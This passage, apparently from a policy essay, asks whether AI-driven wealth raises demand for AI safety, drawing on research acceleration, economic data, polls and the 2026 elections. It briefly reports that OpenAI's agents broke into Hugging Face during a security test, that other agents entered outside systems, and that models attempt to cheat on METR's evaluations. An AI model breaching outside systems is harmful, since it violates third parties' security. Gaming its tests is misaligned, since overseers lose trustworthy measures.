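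The figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Other evidence suggests that some of the acceleration began for different reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures. The cause appears to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

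If AI really has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

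Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. Cotra guesses they have to work about ten times as fast, because they use up the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, moved its forecasts earlier within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

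These forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate, so they don't independently confirm it. The group's simpler methods also give somewhat different results. For example, extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report points to mid-2028.

If capability keeps advancing twice as fast and the hazard follows it, a response that was just quick enough before would be much too slow. Doubling h squares the multiplier, so the hazard would rise 4,096-fold during a three-year lag instead of 64-fold. No real hazard rate could keep growing like that for long, because catastrophe would come first.

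The public may also get the warning late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The speed-up becomes clear when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redaction leaves voters and legislators with a weaker case for acting than the company's own staff have.

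### Can the response speed up too?

People can respond to a hazard before it arrives. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner sets stricter policy when it merely expects faster growth, so demand for safety could rise before both the wealth and the danger.

Anthropic treats expected danger as a reason to act under its own safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. But the policy is a weaker safeguard than a law because the company wrote it and can rewrite it.

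Acting on expectations also requires decent forecasts. Less than three months before the AI Futures Project's November update, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures now imply. If specialists can be that surprised, legislators will struggle to write rules in advance for a particular date. They could instead write rules that take effect when a test shows a certain capability, though such tests are getting harder to run.

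AI could also speed up the work of keeping AI safe. Researchers could use it to find faults in new systems, and regulators could use it to read technical records. In Cotra's simple model, making researchers ten times as fast speeds up work that depends equally on researchers and computing power only about threefold. Safety work that needs little computing power, such as checking a design on paper, could therefore speed up more than building stronger models.

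There are also reasons to expect the opposite. METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks with clear answers, whereas it is often hard to tell whether a safety method has worked, because a system that passes every test may still behave differently outside the tests. People may also remain the slowest part of the process. METR already uses AI to flag attempts to cheat on its time-horizon tests, but several human reviewers then check the flagged cases. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, during which a hazard that doubles every six months would grow by about a third.

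The most direct reply is that governments could restrain the dangerous parts of a technology and leave the rest alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Specialists call this differential technological development. If a hazard doubles every six months, delaying it alone by two years would make it a sixteenth as large at each date as it would otherwise have been, and the rest of the economy could keep growing.

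In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this for long. In a passage that Clancy quotes, von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that secrecy about dangerous work might last about five years, and that any division between useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten. General-purpose AI makes the separation harder, because the skill that helps a model design a vaccine may also help it design a virus.

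Clancy replies that even a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. Five years is short compared with the half-century governments took to deal with leaded petrol, but a hazard that doubles every six months would double ten times in that period. The delay would be most valuable if people used it to develop defences, as in Gan's scenario, where moving computing power to safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe without delaying any advance in AI. Otherwise, they would face the same hazard five years later.

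## How much wealth AI has created, and who receives it

AI can raise demand for safety through wealth only if it makes people richer. By late 2026 it had set off a huge investment boom and made many shareholders wealthier, but had added little to what most households could spend.

### Data centres and imported chips

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI investment was one of the main reasons. Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them.

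Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. This extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because about three-quarters of it went on imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so American GDP doesn't change and the income goes to the chip's makers.

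Rising share prices roughly doubled the effect, to 0.6 percent of GDP, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. That is about $200 billion a year, or some $600 per American if split equally. Furman's estimate comes from a single model and leaves out any productivity gains.

Other estimates differ mainly in how they treat imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn finds that AI-related imports roughly offset AI investment's contribution to third-quarter growth. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a much higher estimate by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. His figure is hard to reconcile with Furman's unless it leaves out most of the imports.

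Even the money that stays in the country doesn't immediately give households more to consume. GDP includes the cost of a data centre as a company builds it, but households benefit later, if its services are worth more to them than they pay. Meanwhile, companies building data centres compete with households for workers, equipment and loans. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent because of high mortgage rates, which economists partly blame on AI spending.

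### Little sign of higher productivity

AI can make a country lastingly richer only if people produce more per hour of work. Output per hour in American businesses rose 2.1 percent over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

AI probably explains little of that. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. The economists did most of their analysis in June 2026, so they may have missed some later gains. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly,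 but calls the signs debatable.

Goldman Sachs found that AI raised productivity by about 30 percent in two specific uses, but found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, according to *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company can cut the time its programmers spend on a task by a third and still produce little more overall if programming is a small part of its work.

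The statistics may also miss some of AI's benefits. The American national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels estimated its effects indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI appears to raise productivity, but the result is weaker when they change their assumptions about when AI became widespread. GDP also largely leaves out the value people get from free chatbots. These can improve people's lives, and so give them more to lose, but they don't give people more money to spend on safety.

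### From modest growth to explosive growth

Economists disagree widely about how much richer AI will make people. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates, calculating that AI would raise the output from a given amount of labour and capital by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

His method multiplies the share of tasks that AI takes over by the average saving on each. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to use for 23 percent of those within a decade. That is 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average saving of 14.4 percent, the gain is:

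0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

The savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and AI can now do far more. If AI did half of all tasks at half the current cost, the same formula would give 25 percent over ten years, or about 2.3 percent a year. The formula is only a rough guide to changes that large, but it shows how much the forecast depends on what AI can do and how quickly companies adopt it.

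The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but they stress that its effect on growth depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A 10 percent gain adds about 1.9 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over five years, and 0.5 points if it takes twenty. Past technologies of this importance spread slowly.

Economies could grow much faster if AI replaces workers instead of just helping them. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020). A factory that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do all the work, including building more robots, that limit would disappear. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year, society reinvests 40 percent of the output, and a tenth of the machines wear out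 each year. The economy then grows by 30 percent a year. If AI also does the research, the machines keep improving and growth can accelerate.

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI argued that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today, though they didn't think anyone should be highly confident of it. Regulation, shortages of materials, or a few jobs that still need people could slow growth. For example, if machines took over 90 percent of the work and the other 10 percent still needed as many hours of human labour per unit of output as before, total output could rise at most tenfold.

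Jones's model of AI risk assumed growth of 10 percent a year, and Growiec and Prettner's assumed 30 percent. National statistics do not yet show growth close to either rate.

### The danger could come first

If AI becomes dangerous before most people get richer, the extra demand for safety will come too late. Suppose incomes grow by 2 percent a year and AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe in two years. People will then be 4 percent richer and, with an income elasticity of 1.5, willing to pay about 6 percent more for safety. Even if incomes grew by 30 percent a year, willingness to pay would little more than double in those two years, while a hazard that doubled every six months would become 16 times as large.

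People who noticed such a hazard would have a strong reason to demand safety, but that reason would be the danger rather than their higher incomes.

AI can become dangerous faster than it can raise incomes across a country. Millions of companies have to buy AI, train their staff and reorganise their work before it raises national income. Someone trying to make a virus needs a laboratory and one sufficiently capable AI system, but doesn't need companies to adopt AI. A developer could also lose control of a system before selling it to anyone.

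Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI's abilities are well ahead of its effect on incomes. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research, but they expect most of its effect on the job market to come later. METR also judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it considered the risk from them still low.

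Some dangers depend on wide adoption. An AI system can't black out a city by mistake until the power company relies on it. In such cases, incomes and danger may rise together, as they did when people bought more cars. But the hopeful argument is weakest for extinction and other irreversible harms, some of which could come from a single system.

### Shareholders and workers

Shareholders have gained sooner than most people because share prices rise when investors expect higher profits, even if those profits are years away. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

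According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares held by households, and the poorer half own about 1 percent. If households own AI shares in the same proportions, a gain of $1 trillion on those shares is worth about $68,000 to the average household in the richest tenth and $150 to the average household in the poorer half.

Most people depend mainly on wages, and workers are getting a smaller share of national income. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr noted in a speech that their share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). It reached a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. On another measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of income in the third quarter. According to the Main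 Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6%* (2026), 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Profits, by contrast, rose 22.8 percent in the year to the second quarter, according to *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* (Batten, 2026).

AI can't have caused most of the fall in workers' share of national income, which began two decades before ChatGPT. Workers' total pay can also rise while their share falls. If national income grew by 30 percent while workers' share fell from 60 to 53 percent, workers as a group would still receive about 15 percent more. But the highest growth forecasts assume that AI replaces most human labour. Nearly all income could then go to the owners of machines, leaving little for people who depend on wages.

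There is some evidence that AI is already holding down pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, an Apollo study, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the occupations that used AI most. It fell by 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners showed no significant effect. They found no effect on employment.

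Other changes since 2023 may have affected the same occupations, so I would give this result little weight on its own. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, calls the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers.

#### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the shortfall came from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

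They also warned that AI may not fully explain the gap, Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and companies may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, but a trend line can't separate these causes from AI's effect.

The report's figures on job advertisements relate more directly to AI. The share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the economy. Some of the industries that use the most AI, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic, so AI may not be the only cause of the drop.

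### When the average doubles but the median doesn't

If the gains from AI go to a few people, average income can rise without changing what the typical voter would pay for safety. Suppose five voters earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $120,000. The average is $60,000 and the median is $50,000. AI then adds $300,000 to the richest voter's income and nothing to anyone else's. The average doubles to $120,000, but the median stays at $50,000.

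Five voters are each willing to give up 1 percent of their income for a safety programme that costs $5,000 a year. At first, they would pay $3,000 in total, so a social planner who adds up willingness to pay rejects the programme. After AI makes one of them richer, the total rises to $6,000, and the planner approves it. But if the cost is split equally, at $1,000 each, four of the five still vote against it. The median voter is still willing to pay only $500.

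If voters instead pay in proportion to their incomes, the programme requires a tax of 0.83 percent, down from 1.67 percent before the boom, and all five support it. The richest voter pays $3,500 of the $5,000. So even highly concentrated wealth can fund safety if governments tax it or make AI companies bear the cost. Those companies and their investors have reason to resist, and they can afford to spend heavily on politics.

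### Could insecurity raise demand instead?

People who gain nothing from AI may want stricter rules for that reason. In Jones's simplest model, people accept a 1 percent annual chance of extinction because AI raises their consumption by 10 percent. Someone whose consumption doesn't rise has no reason to take that risk, whatever their income. They can also support strict limits on AI without giving up much. Polls can test whether people with lower incomes want more regulation of AI.

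Fear of unemployment could add to the pressure for AI safety, but people worried about their jobs may ask mainly for help with jobs. RAISE US, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, has more than $500 million to spend, starting with education and training. Its co-founder, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, warned that unemployment could "destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in fields such as caregiving and education. These plans could help many people, but they don't address safety risks such as the use of AI to design a virus.

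Some rules would protect both jobs and safety. Requiring a hospital pharmacist to check every dose that an AI system recommends would protect the pharmacist's job as well as the patients. A limit on developing more capable systems might slow job losses and reduce the danger of losing control of them. But a ban on replacing office clerks with AI would do nothing about a dangerous system that a company was still developing in its own data centre.

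Insecurity also makes it harder for workers to bargain for safety themselves. Sperling points out that when employers compete for staff, workers can demand better pay and conditions. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to replace her soon is less likely to complain about a near miss with one.

Governments may also fear that strict rules would end the boom. Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would not be a recession, but it could worry a government already facing rising unemployment.

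## What the public asks for on AI, and whether income explains it

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted stricter rules for AI, although AI had not yet made most of them richer. Far fewer ranked it among the country's most important problems, and hardly anyone named it as the main reason for their vote in the November elections.

### What Americans told pollsters

Three national polls asked about AI within about two weeks of each other: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, covered in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026); and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

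| Poll | Who and when | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | Same | What should American AI companies do? | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
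| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Navigator | Americans, early October | Do you want more regulation of AI, or less? | 66% more, 12% less |

The size of the majority depends on the question. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in another September poll, only half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, while 77 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop. The option to stop mentioned evaluating safety, which gave people a reason to choose it.

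Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. The parties are closer on regulation. Navigator found that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans want more of it.

Public support for caution about AI predates the AI boom. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), and 82 percent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. In a 2017 European Union survey, 88 percent said the same.

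The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, and was still 50 percent in 2025.

Support for regulation rose further in Navigator's polls, from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026. With 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, so the rise is probably real but modest.

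### How high a priority is AI?

People can tell a pollster they want safer AI without giving anything up. They show stronger demand for safety when they rank AI above other problems, accept a cost or a delay to make it safer, or change their vote because of it.

Polls taken around the election give very different impressions of how much AI mattered. The figures below come from Navigator, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and a talk by Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as reported in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

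| What people had to do | Subject | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Say how much the issue mattered to their vote (exit polls) | AI data centres | More than half: crucial or a major factor |
| Pick five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | AI | 21% |
| Pick the most important issue facing the country (NBC News) | AI data centres | 3% |
| Say what drove their vote (Cygnal) | AI | 1% |

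These results are compatible. A voter can treat data centres as a major factor, along with healthcare and crime, and still name the cost of living when a pollster allows only one answer. Some people who chose the cost of living may have been thinking of data centres, which they blame for higher electricity bills.

AI is a middling issue for the public. In Navigator's October poll, it was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, which 61 percent of people put in their top five, and jobs, which 44 percent did. In the poll that Gold reports, AI came last of 13 issues. But it is rising quickly. Only 7 percent of people chose it in Navigator's December 2025 poll, and no other issue grew as much during 2026.

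### Would people accept a cost?

Many of the 86 percent who support safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" would welcome slower development for its own sake rather than see it as a sacrifice. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Pollsters could ask a harder question, in which safety means giving up something people want. When Navigator asked Americans to choose the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, half chose its effect on health and science. A pollster could ask those people whether they would still support safety standards that delayed new cancer treatments by two years. Jones's model suggests that many might say no, because people in the model accept a good deal of danger in return for longer lives.

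Naming a price can sharply reduce support, as it has for climate policy. In a 2018 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57 percent of Americans were willing to pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to combat climate change, but only 23 percent were willing to pay $40. Quinnipiac's question about AI standards gave no amount, so it can't show how much, if anything, people would pay for them.

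Putting safety first could also mean losing ground to China. Quinnipiac found that 81 percent of people put safety before innovation, but 69 percent also thought it important to stay ahead of China. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), it is unclear how people would choose between the two. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. This hints that people would choose safety, but AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them.

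#### Votes against data centres

In November 2026 some voters did accept an economic cost to oppose data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures related to data centres. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. More than half of the 41 were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centres outright. These places may lose the jobs, investment and property tax revenue that *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists among the benefits of a data centre.

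Most of these voters were probably trying to protect their towns rather than make AI safer. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 adults about data centres, and 65 percent opposed building one in their community. The researchers also asked people to explain their view in their own words. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), the researchers report that 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, including complaints about noise.

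A data centre is a visible, local nuisance, like smoke, and a town that bans one benefits directly. But the ban doesn't make any AI system less likely to help someone design a virus, and the company can look for a site elsewhere.

Some of the opposition may still have come from unease about AI itself. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called them "soulless", and some wondered whether they would increase surveillance. People who fear AI may have voted against data centres because they had no vote on what a company in California does with its models.

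### Did AI change who won?

Candidates who opposed data centres did well in several important races. Democrats with hard-line policies on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign and beat a Republican whom he called "the face of data centers". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

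The industry's election spending also achieved little. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. By the morning after the election, they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called, having spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

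But 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally, so many of them would probably have lost even without any argument about AI. CBS News (2026) attributes their defeat largely to economic issues. Democrats whose ads featured data centres also tended to do worse than other Democrats, although they may have chosen that message because they were in difficult races.

Exit polls show that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but the issue may not have changed their votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. Republicans are a better test because their views on data centres conflicted with their party loyalty. Most of them opposed having a data centre nearby, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

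Voters who cared about AI safety also had trouble finding a party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. If two candidates hold similar views on AI, even a voter who is very worried about it has no reason to switch over the issue.

Public demand can affect policy without changing who wins, because politicians can respond to it before the election. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. The Texan lost and the Pennsylvanian won. An adviser to Democratic candidates took their shifts as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen their private polling. The 1 percent in Cygnal's poll may therefore understate the influence of public demand.

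### Are richer people more worried?

Most American evidence suggests that richer people are less keen than poorer people to limit AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wealth created demand for safety.

Zhang and Dafoe asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Among people in households earning more than $100,000 a year, 47 percent supported developing it. Among those in households earning less than $30,000, only 24 percent did. The survey took place in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, but Navigator found a similar pattern in 2026:

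| Group | More anxious about AI | More hopeful about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy about their own finances or negative about the economy | 49% | 23% |
| Confident in their own finances or in the economy | 29% | 44% |
| Use AI rarely or never | 58% | 11% |
| Use AI frequently | 26% | 40% |

People who feel financially secure aren't always rich, and confidence in the economy partly depends on which party someone supports. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people grow more fearful of AI as they become financially comfortable. Richer people may expect to gain from AI because they own shares or have jobs that AI helps them do, while many poorer people expect only the risks.

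Women are more anxious about AI than men, and among women, those with a college degree are the most anxious, at 51 percent compared with 45 percent of women overall. So the worry isn't limited to people who know little about AI or expect to lose their jobs to it.

Anxiety about AI is also a poor predictor of support for regulation. Frequent users of AI are much less anxious than other people, but 62 percent of them want more regulation, only four points below the national figure. So do 57 percent of people who say they love the technology. Richer Americans may therefore like AI more and still want nearly as much regulation as everyone else. A breakdown of support for regulation by household income would test the wealth argument better than any of these figures.

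#### Rich and poor countries

Comparisons between countries fit the wealth argument a little better. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of people in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 40 percent did in Canada, 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands.

There are large exceptions. Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. In South Korea only 16 percent were, the lowest share in the survey. South Koreans are on average about three times as rich as Brazilians, so income can't be the main reason for that difference.

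Poorer countries could look more optimistic about AI for any of three reasons besides income. Their people are younger on average, and young people tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. People in richer countries have heard more about AI, including its dangers. And Ipsos surveys people online, so in poorer countries it mostly reaches people who are richer, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole.

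Trust in government also affects public demand for AI safety, but it could raise or lower it. In Pew's survey, 89 percent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans. People who trust their government may worry less because they expect it to control the technology, while those who don't may worry more but may also doubt that new rules would help.

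Many Americans seem to want an independent or bipartisan body to regulate AI. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to do it, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, a third chose a new federal agency, and only 21 percent chose the AI companies. In a poll of voters for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, 74 percent wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

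### What the break-ins changed

In July 2026, during a security test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next two months, the public learned of more cases in which AI agents had entered outside systems during tests. Nobody's income depended on these incidents, so they are a rough natural experiment on whether events can raise demand for safety.

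| Measure | Before July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI among the top five issues (Navigator) | 7% in December 2025 | 11% in August, 16% in September, 21% in October |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | About the same in March | 53% in September |
| Would oppose a data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65% in March | 72% in September |

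The largest change is in how high people rank AI. The share who put it in their top five rose by about half a point a month from December to August, then by about five points a month until October. We would expect this if the incidents had alarmed people.

The break-ins only partly fit the timing of the increases. The August poll came after the Hugging Face break-in, but the biggest increases came in September and October, when leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and the election campaigns were at their height. The warnings and the campaigns may have contributed as much to the increases as the break-ins did, although the break-ins also prompted some of the warnings. After the incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow work on the most advanced models.

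Opposition to data centres rose by seven points, even though the break-ins had nothing to do with where they are built. Support for regulation rose by about as much, six points, and rising electricity prices were making AI less popular during the same months. Support for regulation might therefore have risen by six points without any break-ins, but the tripling in AI's priority is harder to explain without them.

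The incidents seem to have made more people treat AI as urgent, but people's expectations of how it would affect their own lives hardly changed. That makes sense, because a break-in at a technology company doesn't change how well a chatbot helps someone with their homework.

#### Jobs and familiarity

Fear for jobs has probably added to the demand, though it can't account for all of it. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night. Andrew Mamo, the adviser to Democratic candidates, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would end the careers they were just starting.

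When Navigator asked Americans for their top two concerns about AI, 44 percent chose safety and security, which included scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Economic damage, including job losses, and effects on society, such as fake content, were each chosen by 35 percent. Because the safety category is broad, many who chose it may have been thinking of scams. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

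Greater use of AI probably did not cause the increase in worry, since frequent users are more hopeful than other people. They may be hopeful because they have found AI useful, or they may use it because they already liked it. If using AI reassures people, worry could fall as more of them use it at work, even if the most serious dangers are growing.

### Demand before the wealth

Rising income can explain very little of the increase in the importance people gave to AI in 2026. If household incomes had grown by 2 percent between December and October, the income elasticity would have to be about 55 for that growth to triple AI's importance. That is many times higher than any estimate from the wage studies. The comparison is loose, because the share of people who rank AI highly isn't the same as willingness to pay, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

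Past wealth may still matter. Someone struggling to buy food may have little attention left for the dangers of AI, and Americans were already among the richest people in the world. Decades of growth could have made the public ready to react when AI agents started breaking into other companies' systems. That would support the general claim that rich societies care more about safety. But it wouldn't show that a few more years of AI-driven growth will make Americans care much more, especially since the wage studies suggest that the effect of income weakens as people get richer.

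Americans already say they want AI companies to slow down, whereas the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation gives up nothing for safety for another 25 years. Governments therefore don't have to wait for an AI boom to find public support for strict rules.

The same evidence weakens the case for building AI faster so that people become rich enough to demand safety. If most people already want safety, extra wealth would have to help by making them willing to pay more for it or by giving governments more money to enforce the rules.

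Demand that depends on events could also fade, as demand for flood insurance does after a flood. Navigator's October poll came only three months after the Hugging Face break-in. Further incidents could keep AI near the top of people's concerns. But developers are trying to prevent such incidents, and if they prevent only the minor ones, the public may lose interest while the risk of a major one keeps growing.

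## What public demand has produced so far

By early December 2026, public alarm about AI had led to lawsuits, bills and company promises, but no federal safety law in the United States. The main binding rules worldwide predated the July break-ins. Some addressed the gravest dangers, mostly by requiring companies to describe their precautions. The European Union had postponed its stricter rules for more ordinary harms.

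### The rules so far

The European dates below come from the European Commission's *AI Act* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the American dates come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| Rules | Main requirements | When they bind |
|---|---|---|
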